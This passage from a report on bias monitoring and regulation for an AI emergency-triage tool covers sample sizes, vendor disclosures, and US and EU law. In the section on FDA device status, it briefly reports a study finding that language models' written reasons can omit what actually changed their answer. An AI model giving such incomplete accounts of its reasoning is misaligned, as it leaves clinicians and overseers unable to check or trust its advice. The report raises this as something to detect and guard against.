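The developer gets no notice when a hospital's patients or records change. If a clinic across town closes, the department may see more people with limited English. If the hospital starts transcribing conversations automatically, the notes will contain more of the patients' own words, including dialect. A test set built from last year's records would contain few such cases. The developer can ask the hospital to report new forms and services, and can compare each month's records with the test set by age, language, complaint and record length.

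Shadow deployment is a safe way to test a tool on current patients. The tool runs on live records, but staff don't see its answers. The developer can use this to compare an old and a new version on the same day's patients. Hall Render lists shadow deployment among the methods in a discussion paper from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

### What to record, and for whom

For every patient, the developer or hospital should record the tool's level, the nurse's final level, the waiting time and any failure to answer. It should also record outcomes such as intensive care, emergency surgery, death or a return visit within three days. It can then compare these records across patient groups.

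Overrides give an early warning but are hard to interpret. If nurses raise the tool's level for 8% of women and 3% of men, the tool may be underrating women, or the nurses may be more cautious with women. Agreement with the nurses is also less informative after launch because they have seen the tool's answer, so the developer needs clinicians to review a sample of records without seeing it. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that the FDA's discussion paper describes sample-based review by clinicians, regular retesting against preset thresholds, and monitoring for declining performance.

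The clinical studies by Omar, Lee, Young and their colleagues tested models in experiments, but records from Medicare's WISeR pilot show how an AI system performed in daily use. In this pilot, AI helps decide whether Medicare will approve a treatment in advance. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), the AI in Texas approved 62% of requests, and the figure rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them and reversed more than half of the AI's decisions not to approve. The public learned this only because the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for the records.

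Even these figures combine all patients. Reviewers might have reversed 65% of the AI's decisions for one group and 40% for another, and the overall rate could still be above half.

### Why group data are missing

Monitoring by group requires knowing who belongs to each group, and hospitals often don't know. Raman and colleagues point out that disclosing their identities isn't always safe for noncitizens or queer people, and that collecting or inferring this information can expose them to surveillance. They recommend collecting only the details needed and keeping them separate from other data. A July 2026 amendment to the EU's AI Act extended the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias in certain cases, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

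Missing data can also distort the results. Staff may skip the question about race when a patient arrives unconscious, so the records without an answer may include some of the sickest patients. Guessing race from names and addresses fills in the missing answers but hides some of the bias. If two groups are the same size and the guess is wrong for 20% of each, one-fifth of the people in each labelled group will belong to the other, and a true gap of ten points between the groups will look like a gap of six.

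### How long a small group takes to give an answer

Suppose the tool catches 88% of urgent patients overall but only 78% in a small ethnic group. When the comparison group is much larger, the number of urgent patients needed from the small group is roughly:

n = 7.84 × s(1 − s) / d²

Here s is the share of urgent patients the tool catches in the small group, and d is the gap. The constant 7.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual significance threshold of 0.05. In this example, n = 7.84 × 0.78 × 0.22 / 0.10², or about 135.

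A department with 200 patients a day, of whom 20% are urgent and 2% belong to the group, sees an average of 0.8 urgent patients from that group each day. It would need 169 days to see 135 such patients. The table shows how the wait depends on the size of the gap and on missing records.

| Urgent patients caught in the small group | Gap | Urgent patients needed | Days, if every record states the group | Days, if 30% of records don't |
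|---|---|---|---|---|
| 68% | 20 points | 43 | 54 | 77 |
| 78% | 10 points | 135 | 169 | 241 |
| 83% | 5 points | 443 | 554 | 791 |

A five-point gap would take about 18 months to detect. GPT-5 will shut down 16 months after the date in its version name, so a tool built on it would lose its model before the developer could detect the gap. Data from the old model may be little use for judging the new one, so the developer would have to start counting again. Detection would take even longer if clinicians could confirm the true urgency of only a sample of patients.

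Combining records from ten similar hospitals would cut the 554 days to about 55, but it could hide a problem at one of them. The developer can also rerun its counterfactual tests at any time, because they don't require new patients. Those tests will miss a tool that is simply less accurate for the group, so they can't replace monitoring.

Checking more often leads to more false alarms. A developer that tests each month's data separately at the 0.05 threshold has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, even if the tool is fair. The developer should decide beforehand which results should lead to an investigation and which should lead to switching the tool off.

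Complaints can't replace these counts. Raman and colleagues note that people often don't realise that a system has harmed them. A woman who waits two hours with chest pain can't know that the tool would have given a man with the same record a higher priority.

### What to ask the provider

Before signing a contract, the developer should ask for:

- results of the provider's bias tests by group, for the exact version on sale, with the number of cases
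- known limits, including the languages, groups and tasks for which the model performs poorly
- notice of changes to the model, its filters and its default settings, with enough time to run both versions

The developer can borrow a longer list from the US rules for health record software. According to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), the list includes a tool's intended use, the uses it isn't meant for, its training and test data, and whether it uses demographic details.

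Providers already disclose some of this. OpenAI publishes model retirement dates and notice periods. Raman and colleagues report that model cards, which describe a model's intended uses and test results, are now common. But a developer can't tell from a good result on a provider's general bias test how the model will rate chest pain.

A small company may also have too little bargaining power to get anything beyond the public documents. The FDA is considering a partial solution that would let model developers voluntarily file confidential information about their models with the agency. Applied Clinical Trials describes the files as a reference for the FDA, so the company building the triage tool might never see them.

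Hospitals can put pressure on developers in turn. Runquist argues in *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias* (2026) that the leaders who buy these tools have the most direct influence over whether the tools widen disparities. The paper includes sample contract clauses and a checklist to use before purchase.

### A proposal for duties on both companies

Raman and colleagues would make some of these requests mandatory. Providers would have to disclose which companies use their models and for what. A provider that couldn't afford to study how its own decisions affect bias would have to release enough information for outsiders to do it. Companies that build products on the models would have to disclose which groups their users belong to, how the product stores and personalises information, and what people use it for. Sensitive details could go only to auditors and government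 agencies.

These companies would also test their products with real and artificial cases, and let outsiders run some of the tests. They would keep testing after launch, because people may use a product for a task that nobody planned for.

The proposal deliberately sets no limit on how biased a product may be, so a developer could publish a ten-point gap and do nothing about it. Raman and colleagues accept that disclosure doesn't guarantee action, but they cite operators who suspended or changed predictive policing systems after audits exposed racial disparities. They also acknowledge the cost to smaller companies, and note that US federal agencies have struggled to list even their own uses of AI.

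### Failures that many products share

The strongest reason to disclose who uses a model is that many products built on it may all fail the same people, and no single developer can see this happening. Raman and colleagues describe someone who faces the same flawed judgement when applying for a job, a school place and a home.

Suppose patients encounter separate tools for triage, choosing tests and planning discharge, and each tool underrates the needs of 10% of patients. All three tools will fail the same 10% of patients if a shared model causes the same errors in each, but only 0.1% if the errors are independent. Each tool's developer would measure a 10% error rate in both cases.

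Using different models may not solve this, because models from different companies can share biases. Karvonen and Marks gave seven models realistic hiring prompts, and all seven favoured Black candidates over white ones. A hospital could look for shared failures by running all its tools on the same past patients and counting how many patients each combination of tools fails. Finding shared failures across hospitals, employers and lenders would require someone to know which model each product uses.

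### Who is answerable in the United States

US federal law puts the clearest duty on the hospital. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. The 2024 rule that implements it has a section on "Patient Care Decision Support Tools" (Federal Register, 2024). The Salus Group's *HHS Issues New Rule to Strengthen Nondiscrimination Protections* explains that organisations covered by the rule must take steps to identify and reduce discrimination when they use AI in care. Those organisations include healthcare providers, according to McDermott Will & Emery's *10 Takeaways From Section 1557 Nondiscrimination Protections*.

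A company that only sells software to hospitals probably falls outside this rule unless it receives federal health funding itself. But hospitals need evidence that the tool doesn't discriminate, so their contracts can require the company to provide test results, group-level monitoring and corrections. The hospital still has a duty under the rule even if another company trained the model.

The rule's list of protected groups doesn't mention income, insurance, housing or frequent emergency visits, although several of these changed models' decisions in clinical tests. A psychiatric history may be covered as a disability. In June 2026, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS, 2026) announced that a federal court had struck down the rule's gender-identity provisions but that its core protections remained in effect. Transgender patients therefore have less explicit protection under the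 rule, although models in Levartovsky and colleagues' study referred some of them for mental health care more often.

The FDA regulates the tool only if it counts as a medical device. In 2016, Congress exempted decision-support software that meets four conditions. In outline, the software must not analyse medical images or signals, must work with medical information, must support a health professional's decision, and must let that professional independently review the basis for its advice. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains how the FDA now interprets these conditions.

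In January 2026, the FDA relaxed its interpretation in two ways that matter for triage. It no longer treats time-critical use as making software a device, according to the National Law Review. It also said it would not enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions, as Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) explains.

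That doesn't settle the status of the triage tool. For a borderline patient, either level 2 or level 3 may be appropriate. The independent-review condition is also hard for a language model to meet, because its written reasons may omit what changed the answer, as they did in Karvonen and Marks' tests. A tool that quotes the relevant lines of the record and guideline has a better case than one that shows only a level. The developer needs legal advice before launch because, if the tool is a device, the developer would be responsible for its safety even though it rents the model.

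The FDA (2026) published its discussion paper on generative AI devices on 18 August and took comments until 19 October. The paper imposes no duties, but in it the FDA asks how to handle updates by a third-party model developer and who should monitor a device in use, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

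Federal transparency rules are about to shrink. Since January 2025, developers of certified health record software have had to disclose 31 facts about any predictive tool they supply with it and manage the tool's risks. *Decision Support Interventions*, from ONC, the HHS office that runs the certification programme, applies these requirements to tools supplied as part of the certified product. A company selling a separate triage tool is therefore bound only indirectly, if a records company includes the tool in its own product.

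A new rule, HTI-5, removes both requirements. It takes effect on 28 December 2026, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review by Congress's audit office. Nonalgorithmic reports that ONC considered the disclosures burdensome and rarely read by clinicians, and left the safety of algorithms to the FDA and the nondiscrimination rule. Most public comments opposed the change, and some commenters argued that the real readers of the disclosures were hospitals' purchasing and safety teams.

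That objection is persuasive. Many decision-support tools fall outside the FDA's device rules, so for those tools the nondiscrimination rule will be the main federal protection left. It requires hospitals to look for discrimination, but another rule removes some of the information they would use to find it. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 disclosures into their contracts and request them again with every model update.

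### Who is answerable in the European Union

The EU's AI Act uses "provider" for a company that develops an AI system or puts it on the market, and "deployer" for an organisation that uses one. The company selling the triage tool would be the provider, even though it rents the model, and the hospital would be the deployer. Raman and colleagues note that a deployer that makes significant changes to a system may also take on a provider's duties.

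The strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, but the EU postponed them in July 2026. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) gives two dates:

- 2 December 2027 for standalone systems with the uses listed in Annex III of the Act
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by EU product safety law, a group that includes medical devices, according to the National Law Review

Annex III lists emergency patient triage, but a triage tool may also be a medical device, which could change the date that applies. The developer should plan for the earlier date until a lawyer or regulator confirms which one applies.

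The duties include managing risks, documenting the system, keeping logs and monitoring it after launch. The Act also requires data sets to be relevant and sufficiently representative. A developer that didn't train the model can show this for its own test cases and fine-tuning examples, but not for the provider's training text. The EU hasn't yet published the technical standards that will explain how to comply, and the delay was partly meant to allow time to write them.

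Developers and hospitals must already support their staff's understanding of AI, and national authorities gained their enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. Article 53 of the Act also requires suppliers of general-purpose models to give businesses that build on them documentation of the models' capabilities and limits. This gives the triage tool's developer a legal basis for requesting known limits, but Article 53 doesn't specifically require bias results for each patient group.
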